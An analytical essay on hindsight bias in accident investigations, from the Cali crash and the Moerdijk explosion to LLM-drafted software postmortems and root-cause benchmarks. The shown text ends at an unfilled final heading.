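The Cali investigators explained many of the crew's mistakes by haste, citing the first officer's remark about having to scramble and the captain's request at 21:26:01 to keep the speed up in the descent. Dekker objects that they picked fragments from the record, each with its own context, and grouped them under "hurry", a theme they created afterwards to connect a late departure with a crash. His objection is fair for the captain's request, which is unremarkable on a late flight, but he overstates his case. He writes that the fragments come from more than half an hour of flight, whereas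 these two remarks are less than eleven minutes apart. "Scramble" was also the first officer's own description of the situation at the moment of the decision.

An LLM agent could easily make the same error. Once it suspects a cause, it can search a long log for matching lines and put them side by side, leaving out the events between them. People wrote the Cali report, so it is not evidence that models do this, but searching for matches is a normal way for an agent to handle a log that is too long to read.

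Another error is to treat a missed alternative as an explanation. An investigator who works backwards from the crash keeps finding points where a different choice, such as refusing the new runway, would have saved the flight. Dekker accepts that finding these points can help prevent the next accident. But it does not explain why the crew chose as they did, and it makes continuous work look like a series of separate decisions, each with a clear right answer. The crew may not have experienced some of these moments as choices.

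Investigators also compare what people did with every rule and signal they can find afterwards. Boeing, which built the aircraft, listed the indications that would have revealed the left turn, including a curved path on the map display and a bank of about 16 degrees. Dekker distinguishes between data that was physically available and data that people could have noticed, given everything else they were doing. Even Boeing's list mentions the map display only "if selected". A software log has the same limitation, because it can show that a system sent a message but not whether anyone had it on their screen.

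### Reconstructing the entry of "R"

Dekker's alternative starts from local rationality, the assumption that what people did made sense to them, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was. Dekker calls this an empirical regularity, but he also writes that people's actions must make sense to them because otherwise they would act differently. It is hard to see what evidence could count against that. The idea is more useful as a guide for investigators. If an action looks senseless, the investigator probably hasn't yet found out what the person saw or was trying to do.

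The method has five steps and is the core of *The Field Guide*, Dekker's handbook for investigators, first published in 2002. Dekker does not apply all five to Cali, but the official account is detailed enough to try them on the decision to enter R.

1. Describe the events in the language of the people doing the work. At 21:37:29 the captain asks to fly direct to Rozo, and the controller agrees. A pilot types R, picks the first beacon and executes the change, and the aircraft turns left. A phrase like "poor situational awareness" doesn't belong here yet.
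2. Divide the events into episodes and explain where the first one begins. Aeronautica Civil begins its series of errors with the acceptance of runway 19. Beginning about a minute earlier, when the computer removed Tulua from the display, gives the equipment a larger role.
3. Work out what the situation looked like at the time. The chart showed Rozo as R. The computer listed the beacons filed under R, nearest first, and Rozo was not among them. In simulator tests, entering R drew a dashed white line that ran off the map toward the east-northeast. The mistake was therefore visible to a pilot who had the map up and looked at it.
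4. Identify people's goals, their focus of attention and the knowledge they were using. The pilots were trying to lose height, read a new chart and work out their position, all at once. They knew the computer as a highly reliable machine, and nobody had told them that R on the chart and R in the computer were different beacons.
5. Restate the events in general terms, and link each term to the evidence. One version would be that a busy crew relied on the computer's nearest-first order and did not check the result.

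The fifth step allows investigators to compare accidents. Aeronautica Civil compared the Cali crash with a Thai Airways crash near Kathmandu in 1992. The Thai Airways pilots were still working with their computer when they flew into a mountain, unaware that their beacons were behind them. American had used that accident in a training session for more than 95% of its pilots, probably including the two on Flight 965. Dekker would call this inert knowledge, which people have learned but don't recall when they need it.

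The fourth step is partly guesswork, because the flight recorder did not store what the pilots typed or which displays they had selected. Aeronautica Civil complained that this had hampered its work. Dekker concedes that any reconstruction is tentative, and wants investigators to link each conclusion to the record so that others can check it. This would be a good requirement for LLM-written reviews, since a model can attach a timestamp to every claim. But if the log doesn't show what someone was thinking, a model could just as easily supply a plausible motive with no basis in it.

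### What aviation rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for accident investigation. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators may still do that, but in separate proceedings. Since 2016 ICAO has also required countries to have an investigation authority independent of their aviation authorities. Aeronautica Civil, which investigated the Cali crash, did not have this independence.

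ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) divides the final report into factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, in that order. The factual section records what happened without discussing its significance. In the analysis, investigators test explanations against those facts, introduce no new facts, and give their reasons for rejecting any explanation. The conclusions may not be more certain than the analysis, so a cause described as "likely" in the analysis must still be "likely" in the conclusions.

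The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follows much the same order and ends its conclusions with a statement of probable cause. Federal regulations define its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The board helped investigate the Cali crash, and its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) contains 17 numbered recommendations to the US aviation regulator. Hindsight can still enter the wording of its reports. Dekker quotes a 1995 NTSB report on another crash, in which the board wrote that the airplane "could have overcome the windshear encounter" if the crew had held a certain nose angle, set a certain thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule.

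ICAO gives an example of how to word causes without implying blame. It replaces "the flight crew's mismanagement of the aircraft's airspeed" with a statement that the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 16 knots above its reference speed. This is an improvement because it replaces a judgment of the crew with a measurement. In the same example, ICAO rewords the failure of airport managers to identify and correct poor drainage as "the known and uncorrected lack of runway drainage". This wording leaves out the managers, but the word "known" is now a claim about what somebody knew before the accident, and it needs evidence from that time.

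Unlike outcome masking in experiments, these rules don't hide the outcome from investigators and only restrict what they may do with it. Separating facts from analysis is probably the most useful restriction, because readers can see the evidence before the interpretation. But investigators select those facts knowing how the flight ended. ICAO tells them to begin far enough back to include the significant events, and usually only the accident shows which events those were. The Cali report's history of the flight mentions the crash in its first sentence. A language model given only the factual part of such a report would therefore still be judging with hindsight.

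ICAO limits how much an event's outcome affects whether it is investigated. For all but the smallest aircraft, countries must also investigate serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. ICAO says these differ from accidents "only in the result". If Flight 965 had cleared the ridge by 100 feet, it would probably have counted as a serious incident, and investigators could have examined the same entry of R on a flight that landed safely. A company that reviews only its outages has no near misses to compare them with.

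### Evidence that these methods reduce the bias

The evidence for Dekker's steps is limited. He argues for them from examples and does not report a trial comparing investigators who used them with investigators who did not. He also writes that the systematic investigation of human contributions to accidents is not yet well established.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on other people and other tasks. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, reviewed research on hindsight bias for teachers who run medical simulations and discuss them with students afterwards. In their view, only explaining how things could have turned out differently had consistently reduced the bias. That may be too optimistic, since the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues was discouraging.

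This is mostly compatible with Dekker's warning about counterfactuals, which concerns a different exercise. Dekker objects to changing what the crew did and presenting the change as an explanation ("if they had refused the runway, they would have lived"). The more promising exercise keeps the crew's actions the same and imagines a different outcome. For Cali, a reviewer would explain why accepting runway 19 could well have led to a normal landing, given the calm wind, the clear night and two experienced pilots. Motavalli and Nestel advise stopping at two or three such explanations, because struggling to think of more can make the actual outcome seem even more inevitable.

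Motavalli and Nestel also report that watching a video of past events can increase hindsight bias, apparently because it shows the events leading smoothly to their outcome. A written timeline that ends with the crash might do the same, which would be a problem for Dekker's first step. They suggest pausing a simulation to discuss it before the outcome occurs. An investigator could similarly stop the cockpit transcript at 21:36:38 and ask a colleague what the crew should do next, but the colleague would have to be unaware of the accident.

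### Accountability

A common objection to this approach is that it excuses poor performance. If every action made sense to the person who took it, it seems that nobody is ever at fault. At Cali, one pilot changed course without the verification and the colleague's approval that American Airlines required, and both let the descent continue after losing track of their position. As a result, 159 people died, and their families could reasonably expect investigators to state these failures plainly.

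Dekker's approach does not prevent that. Explaining why a pilot skipped a check is different from approving of it, and separate legal proceedings remain available. ICAO also tells investigators not to withhold a cause just because readers might infer blame from it. Software companies have adopted a similar principle in the blameless postmortem.

Concentrating on the crew can also let others avoid responsibility. Jeppesen, which supplied both the chart and the computer's database, told the investigators that the Colombian government had given the letter R to both beacons. Boeing had already developed software that kept the intermediate points on the display, but American's aircraft did not have it. Punishing the pilots, had they lived, would have fixed neither problem. Aeronautica Civil addressed both in its recommendations, which call for changes to charts, databases and displays as well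 as to training. Later methods such as CAST make the search for causes beyond the operators more systematic.

This answer is convincing for prevention, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Local rationality cannot separate a reasonable mistake from a reckless one, because both made sense to somebody at the time. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what other people did in the same position. If most of American's crews executed such changes without the second pilot's approval, the omission reflects more on the airline than on these two men. If hardly any did, a finding against them would be fair whether or not they had crashed. Aeronautica Civil does not report how often other crews skipped the check, and American's training records showed only whether a pilot had passed or failed. In a software company, an LLM agent with several months of logs could often count how many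 engineers had skipped the step under review when nothing went wrong.

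## The Moerdijk reactor explosion and systems-based causal analysis

The probable causes in the Cali report concern only the two pilots. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to trace causes further up, through managers, designers and regulators. One of its stated goals is to minimize hindsight bias. Her worked example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on June 3, 2014. She first analyzed it in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, for a European comparison of methods in 2016–17, and used it again in her 2019 CAST Handbook. She worked from the official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), published by the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), which investigates causes separately from the question of guilt.

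### The explosion

The reactor was part of a unit that makes ingredients for plastics. Every three or four years, staff replace the reactor's catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the reaction, and restart the unit. They soak the new pellets by circulating liquid ethylbenzene, which they then warm. Everyone involved, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, this belief went back to a 1977 test with the catalyst then in use.

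On the evening of the accident, the flows of nitrogen and ethylbenzene were too weak or unstable to wet all the pellets. In the dry patches, ethylbenzene reacted with the newer catalyst, and there was too little liquid to carry the heat away. The hot spots started a second reaction, which released gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a neighboring vessel rose so high that an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose from a normal 7 bar to more than 93 bar within about two minutes. At 22:48 the reactor exploded, injuring two workers and throwing debris up to 800 meters.

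Leveson points out that none of the safety equipment failed before the vessels burst. It worked as its designers intended, but in a situation they had thought impossible. An investigator who looked only for a broken part would find very little, and would probably look next at what the operators did.

### The safety control structure

Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst first draws the safety control structure, a diagram of everyone and everything responsible for preventing a particular hazard. At Moerdijk the reactor is at the bottom. Above it come the process control software, the operators, the plant's managers and safety staff, Shell's design organization and head office, and the Dutch regulators. The diagram has four basic elements:

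- A controller is a person, program or organization that has to keep something within safe limits.
- Control actions are what the controller can do, such as opening a valve or approving a procedure.
- Feedback is the information that comes back, such as a temperature reading or an audit.
- A process model is what the controller believes about the state of the thing under control and how it will respond.

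Controllers act on their process model, which feedback keeps up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, a controller can do something dangerous that looks correct given that model. Leveson calls this an unsafe control action. The term also covers omitting a necessary action, acting at the wrong time, and continuing an action for too long or stopping it too soon.

### The panel operator's decision to add heat

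The panel operator ran the restart from the control room. At about 21:30 he applied more heat to the ethylbenzene. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of the handbook, divides the method into five steps. Leveson's material is detailed enough to apply all five to the operator's decision to add heat.

1. Assemble the basic information. The hazard is an explosion or fire, and the safety constraint is that runaway reactions must not occur. The analyst lists the events without conclusions or blame. The operator started circulating ethylbenzene at 20:15 and heating it at 20:56. At 21:00 he saw that the temperature was rising too slowly, and about half an hour later he added heat. The temperature then climbed faster than the planned 50°C per hour.
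2. Model the control structure. The operator was above the control software and below the plant's management. Shell had configured the software for normal production, so during a restart he had to adjust the heat by hand.
3. Examine each component. One of the operator's responsibilities was to avoid heating the unit too quickly, so adding the heat was an unsafe control action. The analyst then asks why it seemed right. His screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. The design data set a limit of 30°C per hour, but the work instructions left it out, and he had agreed on 50°C with the team leader and a process engineer. He had also never restarted this unit after a catalyst change.
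4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Operators had written the work instructions themselves, and safety engineers had not reviewed them. Important information had disappeared between the unit's designers and the people running it. Shell had a procedure for assessing the risk of changes, but nobody had applied it to the heating rate.
5. Recommend changes. Leveson proposes automated help during every phase of operation, training for restarts, a better process for writing instructions, and a named person to check that operators have the experience for the job.

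An investigator who looked no further than the operator's actions would probably recommend retraining him. That would do little to help the next operator, who would have the same screens and instructions.

### From "failed to" to missing feedback

Henderson's summary gives "should have", "could have" and "if only" as clues to hindsight bias. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis treats all such phrases as instances of it. That is too broad, because a should-have finding can rest on evidence from before the accident. It also misses sentences like "The operators did not respond to alarms", which contains none of the listed phrases but which most readers would take as a criticism. Software could easily search an LLM-written review for these phrases, but the result would be a rough guide at best.

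The question in the third step, why the action seemed right, is more useful. It applies local rationality, as Dekker does, but the answer has to name a part of the control structure. The table applies this question to five criticisms of the Moerdijk operators.

| Criticism | Circumstances in Leveson's analysis | Revised finding |
|---|---|---|
| They added too much heat | The screens did not show the rate of temperature increase | Missing feedback |
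| They did not notice the hot spots | The reactor had too few temperature sensors | Missing feedback |
| They did not respond to alarms | Alarms went off regularly during the shift, and earlier restarts had also been unstable | Flawed process model: the operators took danger signs for normal fluctuations |
| They let the nitrogen flow fall too low | Engineers did not consider the flow critical, and the instructions omitted the required 475 kg per hour | Flawed process model, shared with the engineers |
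| They did not reopen the gas outlet | Someone had reopened it after an earlier closure, and the official report doesn't explain why nobody did so again | None yet |

In the last row, Leveson asks questions instead of guessing. She asks what else the operator was doing and whether the closure set off an audible alarm, since the only sign of it in the official report is one message in a long string of others. A prompt based on CAST should likewise accept "unknown" as an answer and ask what information would settle the matter, to discourage the model from inventing a motive.

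An explanation sympathetic to the operator still needs evidence. HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit*, a guide for industrial investigators, gives an example of a good finding, in which an operator opened the wrong valve because it was next to the right one and was the same color. This is better than "the operator was careless", but to support this causal claim, the investigator would need the operator's account or signs that other people had confused the same two valves.

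Knowledge of the outcome also affects Leveson's own wording. She describes the operators as adding heat "at a time when heat was increasing precipitously". But in her account of the evening, the operator added heat because the temperature was rising too slowly, and the steep rise came afterwards. The phrase may refer to a second opening of the steam valve, which she mentions without giving a time. Leveson (2026) is harsher in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, where she writes that the operators increased the heat "when it was already too high". Anyone reading only that sentence would think the operators had ignored what was on their screens.

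### Hindsight about managers and designers

Asking why an operator's action made sense usually leads to someone else's decision, and the analyst also knows how that one turned out. Leveson writes that the gaps in the work instructions "should have been easily identified in any review". By her own rule, this is hindsight bias about the reviewers. She knew which missing numbers had mattered, but a reviewer before the accident would have had a long document in which any omission might be harmless.

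Public judgments of the accident also focused on the company. A prosecutor argued that Shell had not done all it could to prevent the blast (DutchNews.nl, 2019), and the court agreed that Shell's precautions were insufficient (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019). Hindsight bias can affect judgments of companies as much as judgments of operators. *IOSH conference 2012 warp factor*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, argues that hindsight bias was a major factor in the inquiry into the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

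Someone who had never heard of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant could still conclude from two earlier events that Shell should have rethought its assumptions. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, a consultancy's summary of the official report, describes a runaway reaction at Moerdijk in 1999, after Shell had repeatedly stated that this could not happen in that reactor. Another runaway, at a Shell plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, reached temperatures hundreds of degrees above the earlier estimates. Shell did not rethink its assumptions after either event.

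The evidence about the catalyst is weaker. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, which left more of a reactive chromium compound in the pellets. The safety sheet listed the new composition without marking it as a change, and Shell's engineers assumed the catalyst was the same as before. To call this a missed warning, an investigator would need to know how many such sheets the engineers received and how often a change in composition had mattered. The disk-space alert presents the same difficulty.

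The engineers also had a reason for not checking. In a talk reported in KIVI's *Boom what happened*, Shell's principal technical safety engineer explained that the company's tests for runaway reactions left out this reaction because everybody considered the liquid inert. Their false belief therefore kept them from running the test that would have corrected it. CAST handles this well because the analyst can describe both the designers and the operator as people with a flawed process model and no feedback to correct it.

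An LLM agent would find the upper levels harder to analyze than the lower ones. Logs record an operator's commands to the second, but they seldom cover the meeting where someone decided not to automate restarts. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that investigators so often blame operators because it is difficult to continue tracing causes back "through" a human. A model with only the log has the same difficulty. If the prompt also requires it to find management failures, it may infer them just because there was an accident.

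### How the method shapes the findings

Investigators using different methods tend to find different causes. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined the accident models in eight accident-investigation manuals. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight models described causes as combining in complex but essentially linear sequences, and Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model they start from. Since they studied manuals, their work is better evidence of what investigators are likely to look for than of how much two real investigations would differ.

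Leveson wrote her analysis for a European exercise in which four analysts mostly used different methods on the same accident. The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service, collected the results. One analyst used AcciMap, which charts the links between causes at different levels, from the equipment up to the government. Another used Storybuilder, a database that records which safety barriers failed and which management failures lay behind them. A third method, STEP, plots what each person or machine did along a timeline, but its analyst did not apply it to Moerdijk in detail.

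When asked, the Storybuilder analyst reported no serious gaps in the information. The AcciMap analyst wanted to know more about senior managers' decisions, and Leveson had several dozen unanswered questions about why the accident happened. All of them had the official report, so the gaps they noticed depended on the information their methods required.

Leveson told the group that CAST had produced much more useful information than other methods in dozens of earlier evaluations. Two of the other analysts reasonably asked for proof. Leveson invented CAST, and nobody else applied it to Moerdijk, so we cannot tell from the exercise whether the results came from the method or the analyst, or whether two people using CAST would agree. With a language model, consistency would at least be easy to measure by running the same analysis in many separate sessions and counting how often each finding recurs.

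A longer list of causes is not necessarily more accurate. Leveson acknowledges that some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board criticized the number of recommendations in a CAST analysis of the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. Spreading blame over forty findings puts less of it on the operator, but each finding may still depend on hindsight.

There is also a more basic problem with the theory behind CAST, which Leveson calls STAMP. It holds that every accident has the same root cause: the control structure was inadequate to prevent it. Once an accident has happened, this can hardly be false. In a paper on biases in safety management, Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that people explain major accidents in hindsight as fitting an existing theory, so even a disaster may not prove the theory wrong. An analyst who searches a plant's management for flaws after an explosion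 will find some, but won't learn whether plants that never exploded have just as many.

Besides Moerdijk, Shell had three other plants with almost the same process, two in Singapore and one in Nanhai. Analysts could examine the control structures of all four without knowing which one had exploded. If they found the same flaws at every plant, those flaws might still be worth fixing, but they would not explain why the explosion happened at Moerdijk.

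### A comparison with the outcome hidden

One study came fairly close to this design. Leveson's 2026 paper describes a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues of STPA and HAZOP at a fertilizer plant. STPA is a related method in which analysts use the same kind of control structure to look for hazards before an accident. HAZOP is the chemical industry's usual method, in which a team works through a design and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its intended value.

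An expert HAZOP team analyzed the plant before it opened and listed 436 actions, but did not anticipate a hydrogen fire that later occurred there. A separate team that knew nothing about the fire then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant began operating. Leveson reports that this team identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and time.

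This applies outcome masking to an engineering analysis. It suggests that analysts can find a real weakness in a control structure without knowing where the accident happened, which answers part of the objection that such weaknesses are visible only in hindsight.

The comparison was uneven, however, because HAZOP had already missed the fire and so could not have outperformed STPA. Leveson gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations, so it is unclear how many false alarms accompanied the correct prediction. One of the study's researchers, John Thomas, is also her co-author on the STPA handbook. The study tested STPA, so it does not show whether CAST reduces hindsight bias in people who already know the outcome. Testing that would require giving reviewers the Moerdijk record up to 21:30, with or without the outcome and with or without CAST, and comparing their estimates of the risk.

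*CAST for AI Systems* (2025), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, applies CAST to incidents involving AI, but people do the analysis. A language model could follow the five steps as a template, which would probably produce fewer findings that end with an operator's mistake. But it would still have information about the explosion while filling in the template. The fertilizer study suggests checking the findings by giving a separate session only the system's description and the records from before the incident, and asking it to identify unsafe control actions. If that session also flags that the screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising, the finding does not depend on knowledge of the outcome.

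## Incident reviews written by language models at software companies

Many software companies write blameless postmortems, which are reviews of an incident's causes that don't accuse anyone. In *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?*, Dmitry Kolesnikov (2025) traces the practice to Google's handbook for reliability engineers. Google's main rule for writers is to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, which applies the principle of local rationality. Etsy's facilitation guide also warns against presenting actions that nobody took as causes.

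These rules work best in a meeting, where a facilitator can interrupt someone who says "you should have seen it". A language model follows them only if someone puts them in the prompt, and it picks up the headings of a postmortem template ("Root causes", "Preventive actions") more readily than the attitude behind them. Two companies have described their systems in enough detail to show what the models receive and what people check.

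### Datadog's drafting tool

Datadog sells monitoring software, and its tool writes a first draft of a postmortem for an engineer to finish. Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024), in *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A program collects the structured record of the incident, including alerts, graphs and fields such as "Customer Impact" that responders fill in by hand. It adds the discussion from related channels on Slack, a workplace chat service.
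2. The program replaces suspected passwords and other secrets with placeholders, and restores them after the model has answered.
3. Each section of the template has its own instruction. The tool sends these to several models at once, using cheaper models for simple sections and GPT-4 for harder ones.
4. Further model calls check facts, delete repetition and tidy the format.
5. The engineer receives a document labeled as a draft, with the machine-written text marked, and edits it.

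Generating the sections in parallel cut the waiting time from over 12 minutes to under one minute. It also made the sections overlap, especially "What Happened" and "Root Cause". The team spent more than 100 hours adjusting the instructions until the sections fitted together.

Most of the safeguards are meant to stop the model from making things up. The team lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and had the tool cite specific Slack messages for important statements. Engineers can read and change the instructions in the template. These measures improve accuracy, but a draft could cite a genuine message from 14:02 and still overstate how clear the disk warning was at the time.

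The models also had trouble with statements that went out of date. Someone would write early on that an outage affected all regions, someone else would later establish that only customers connected to US West had lost data, and the draft would repeat the first statement, which misdescribed the outage. A good timeline needs both statements, each with its time, because the early one is the best evidence of what responders believed when they made their first decisions. A tool that learned to keep only the latest version would describe the outage better but make those decisions harder to understand.

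Since each section has its own prompt, a company could have the model write the section on decisions using only the messages sent before each decision. Le and colleagues do not describe doing this. Their tool starts from the record of the whole incident, after the team has resolved it.

Datadog compared the drafts with postmortems written by people. The drafts described exact events well, but people better explained the surrounding infrastructure and what to do next, as expected given that the models had no data about the infrastructure. The first version worked best for incidents of low to middling severity. A current model would probably write a better draft than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but it would still have the same inputs.

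### Zalando's pipeline

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses language models to read postmortems that its engineers have already written. It had thousands, and reading one carefully takes 15 to 20 minutes. The company wanted to know why its datastores (the databases and storage services behind its shop) kept appearing in incidents. Kolesnikov describes five stages.

| Stage | Input | Output |
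|---|---|---|
| Summarization | One postmortem | A short account of the issue, root causes, impact, resolution and preventive actions |
| Classification | The summary and a list of datastores | The datastores directly linked to the incident, or "None" |
| Analysis | The summaries for one datastore | A digest of up to five sentences per incident |
| Patterns | All the digests | One page on recurring failures |
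| Opportunity | The patterns and the original postmortems | Proposals for investment |

At first, people checked every digest against the original postmortem and voted it up or down. After the system improved, they checked a random 10–20% of the summaries in each batch. They still edit the final report.

The early versions used small models, which invented material in up to 40% of cases. One wrote a plausible account of a failure that never happened in DynamoDB, an Amazon database. The database's name had appeared only in the title of a linked document. Stricter prompts and human checking brought the rate below 15%, and larger models made it negligible.

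A more persistent error is what Kolesnikov calls surface attribution error, in which the model attributes an incident to a technology because its name is prominent in the text, not because it caused the incident. Even with Claude Sonnet 4 and examples of the mistake in the prompt, the error rate is still about 10%. If that held for 1,000 incidents, about 100 would be attributed to the wrong datastore, and people checking a 10–20% sample would come across 10 to 20 of them. That rate may be tolerable in a one-page summary of trends, but it would be poor for a document about one team's outage.

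The pipeline cut the analysis from days to hours. It also drew attention to untested configuration changes, which led Zalando to build an automatic check that Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later datastore incidents.

None of the human checks concerned hindsight, though, and the pipeline can easily pass it on because its input consists of conclusions by people who knew how each incident ended. One of the published sample summaries lists among the causes "insufficient integration testing that would have caught" the fault. This is a judgment about what the engineers should have done. Checkers would be right to upvote a digest that repeats it accurately, because they compare the digest with the postmortem, not with what the engineers knew before the release. The summarization prompt also removes speculation as noise, but some of that speculation may be the only record of how uncertain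 things looked at the time.

Counting findings such as a missing test over several years makes them look better supported than they are, because Zalando's pipeline analyzes only postmortems, which don't show how many successful releases also lacked a test. There is better evidence for the company's configuration check, because it stopped some later incidents.

### Correlation and cause at Anthropic

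Anthropic uses its Claude models when its own service fails. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in 2026, reliability engineer Alex Palcuie discusses how well this works. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a burst of server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and then that they belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug.

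Palcuie trusts Claude much less to explain what the evidence means. When Claude answers a long prompt, the servers save intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every word. If they lose the cache, they have to redo a great deal of work. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors begin, and both fall together. Each time he showed Claude such a graph, it answered that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. He had corrected it six or seven times. He says that an instruction about the cache can fix this case, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in others.

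A mistake like this could easily lead to unfair blame. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that the service ran out of capacity, the obvious next step is to say that somebody should have ordered more servers, which blames the team for a shortage that never existed. This can happen without hindsight bias, because the error is about the cause, but a reviewer who already believes the team was careless is unlikely to check the cause again.

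Palcuie also has Claude draft postmortems from the Slack channel, a meeting transcript and a template based largely on Google's. He finds the drafts readable but "really bad at root causes", because they name one cause when there are usually several. Claude also lacks the history, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. His team tells it to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and the postmortem isn't official until people have resolved every todo.

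Engineers can also mistake an incidental change for the cause of an incident. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at a large cloud company who saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. The real cause was an overloaded container (an isolated unit of running software), and the drop in sessions was incidental. The engineer then wrote down that session counts fluctuate under load. Such a note helps with diagnosis and could also protect the next engineer from a finding that they "ignored" a drop in sessions. This is one engineer's experience, without counts of how often such mistakes happen.

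### How often models find the cause

Researchers have measured diagnosis much more thoroughly than any other part of a review. The best-known test is *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where RCA stands for root-cause analysis. It contains 335 failures from three business systems (a bank, a telecom company and an online market), together with 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and records of requests.

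For each failure, the model is told that something went wrong within a given 30-minute window. It must identify one or more of three things: the component where the failure began, the reason and the starting time. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that components and reasons must come from a fixed list and that a case counts as correct only if every requested item is right. The time must be within 60 seconds of the correct time. A model that names the right server and minute but gives the reason as "memory" when the answer is "processor" therefore fails the case, though a separate score gives partial credit.

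| System tested on OpenRCA | Model | Cases | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 335 | 11.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Two models | Full benchmark | 40.6–43.9% |
| General coding agent, in Huang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Latest fifth | 44.9% |
| Same agent after learning from earlier incidents, in Huang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Latest fifth | 58.0% |

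The last two figures are averages over the three systems. The best result varied widely between them, with 72.7% for the telecom company, 64.2% for the bank and 37.1% for the market. The telecom figure also rests on very few cases, since 72.7% is 8 out of 11. The agent with the best result had studied the earlier four-fifths of the incidents with the correct answers supplied, much as an engineer learns a system over several years. It would probably do worse at a company that had not recorded the true causes of its incidents.

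Wang and colleagues got their result by dividing the work between ordinary code, which finds and condenses the abnormal measurements, and the model, which only has to interpret them. Most of the remaining errors came from the model misjudging evidence that the code had already given it. This fits Palcuie's experience that Claude gathers evidence better than it interprets it.

Newer tests give similar or lower scores. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 tasks in which a model gets a snapshot of a failed system and lists the components responsible. A list that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed components that are true causes, so naming the only true cause and one wrong component scores 50%. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%.

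In *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, models investigate a running online shop with 19 services, sometimes starting with only "users are reporting site issues". The strongest of five models found every cause in 25.3% of the incidents of medium difficulty and in 10% of the hardest. Models often named the most visible symptom instead of the cause. The test comes from Traversal, which sells AI tools for this work and has an interest in showing that general models are not enough. Still, unlike most incident reviews, it includes tasks in which nothing is wrong and the right answer is that there was no incident.

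A language model can give a correct answer without a sound diagnosis. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the second version of OpenRCA checks the steps between cause and symptom as well as the final answer, and a large share of the correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, also examined the intermediate reasoning of six models and sorted its faults into 16 types. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, which amounts to outcome bias.

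### What the accuracy scores leave out

All of these scores measure whether a model found what broke. They don't measure whether it would judge a decision fairly, because the answers don't include such judgments. For Knight Capital, a perfect answer in OpenRCA's format would name the eighth server, the missing code and the time the market opened. It would not address whether the technician should have noticed the omission, or whether the 97 e-mails were a clear warning. In several of the benchmarks, the researchers caused the faults themselves, so there was no engineer's decision to judge.

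The tests also let the models use the outcome, which is appropriate when looking for a cause. A model could diagnose every case correctly and still overestimate how foreseeable each failure was. Better diagnosis would at least remove some unfair findings, such as blame for a capacity shortage that never happened.

ITBench-AA's scoring conflicts with blameless practice because it penalizes a model for naming contributing components beyond the true root causes. That penalty makes sense in a test that needs a definite answer, but a postmortem that named only the root causes would have the fault Palcuie complains about.

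Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, addressed fairness more directly when they investigated why their own agent failed on OpenRCA. They gave a second model the correct answer and had it decide whether the available evidence could have led the agent there. They warn that a model with the answer can construct a chain of evidence that the data alone would not have singled out, and that their method counts such a case as the agent's error. The number of excusable failures they report is therefore a minimum. An LLM reviewing an engineer's decision likewise has an answer that the engineer did not have.

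### Should a model write the review?

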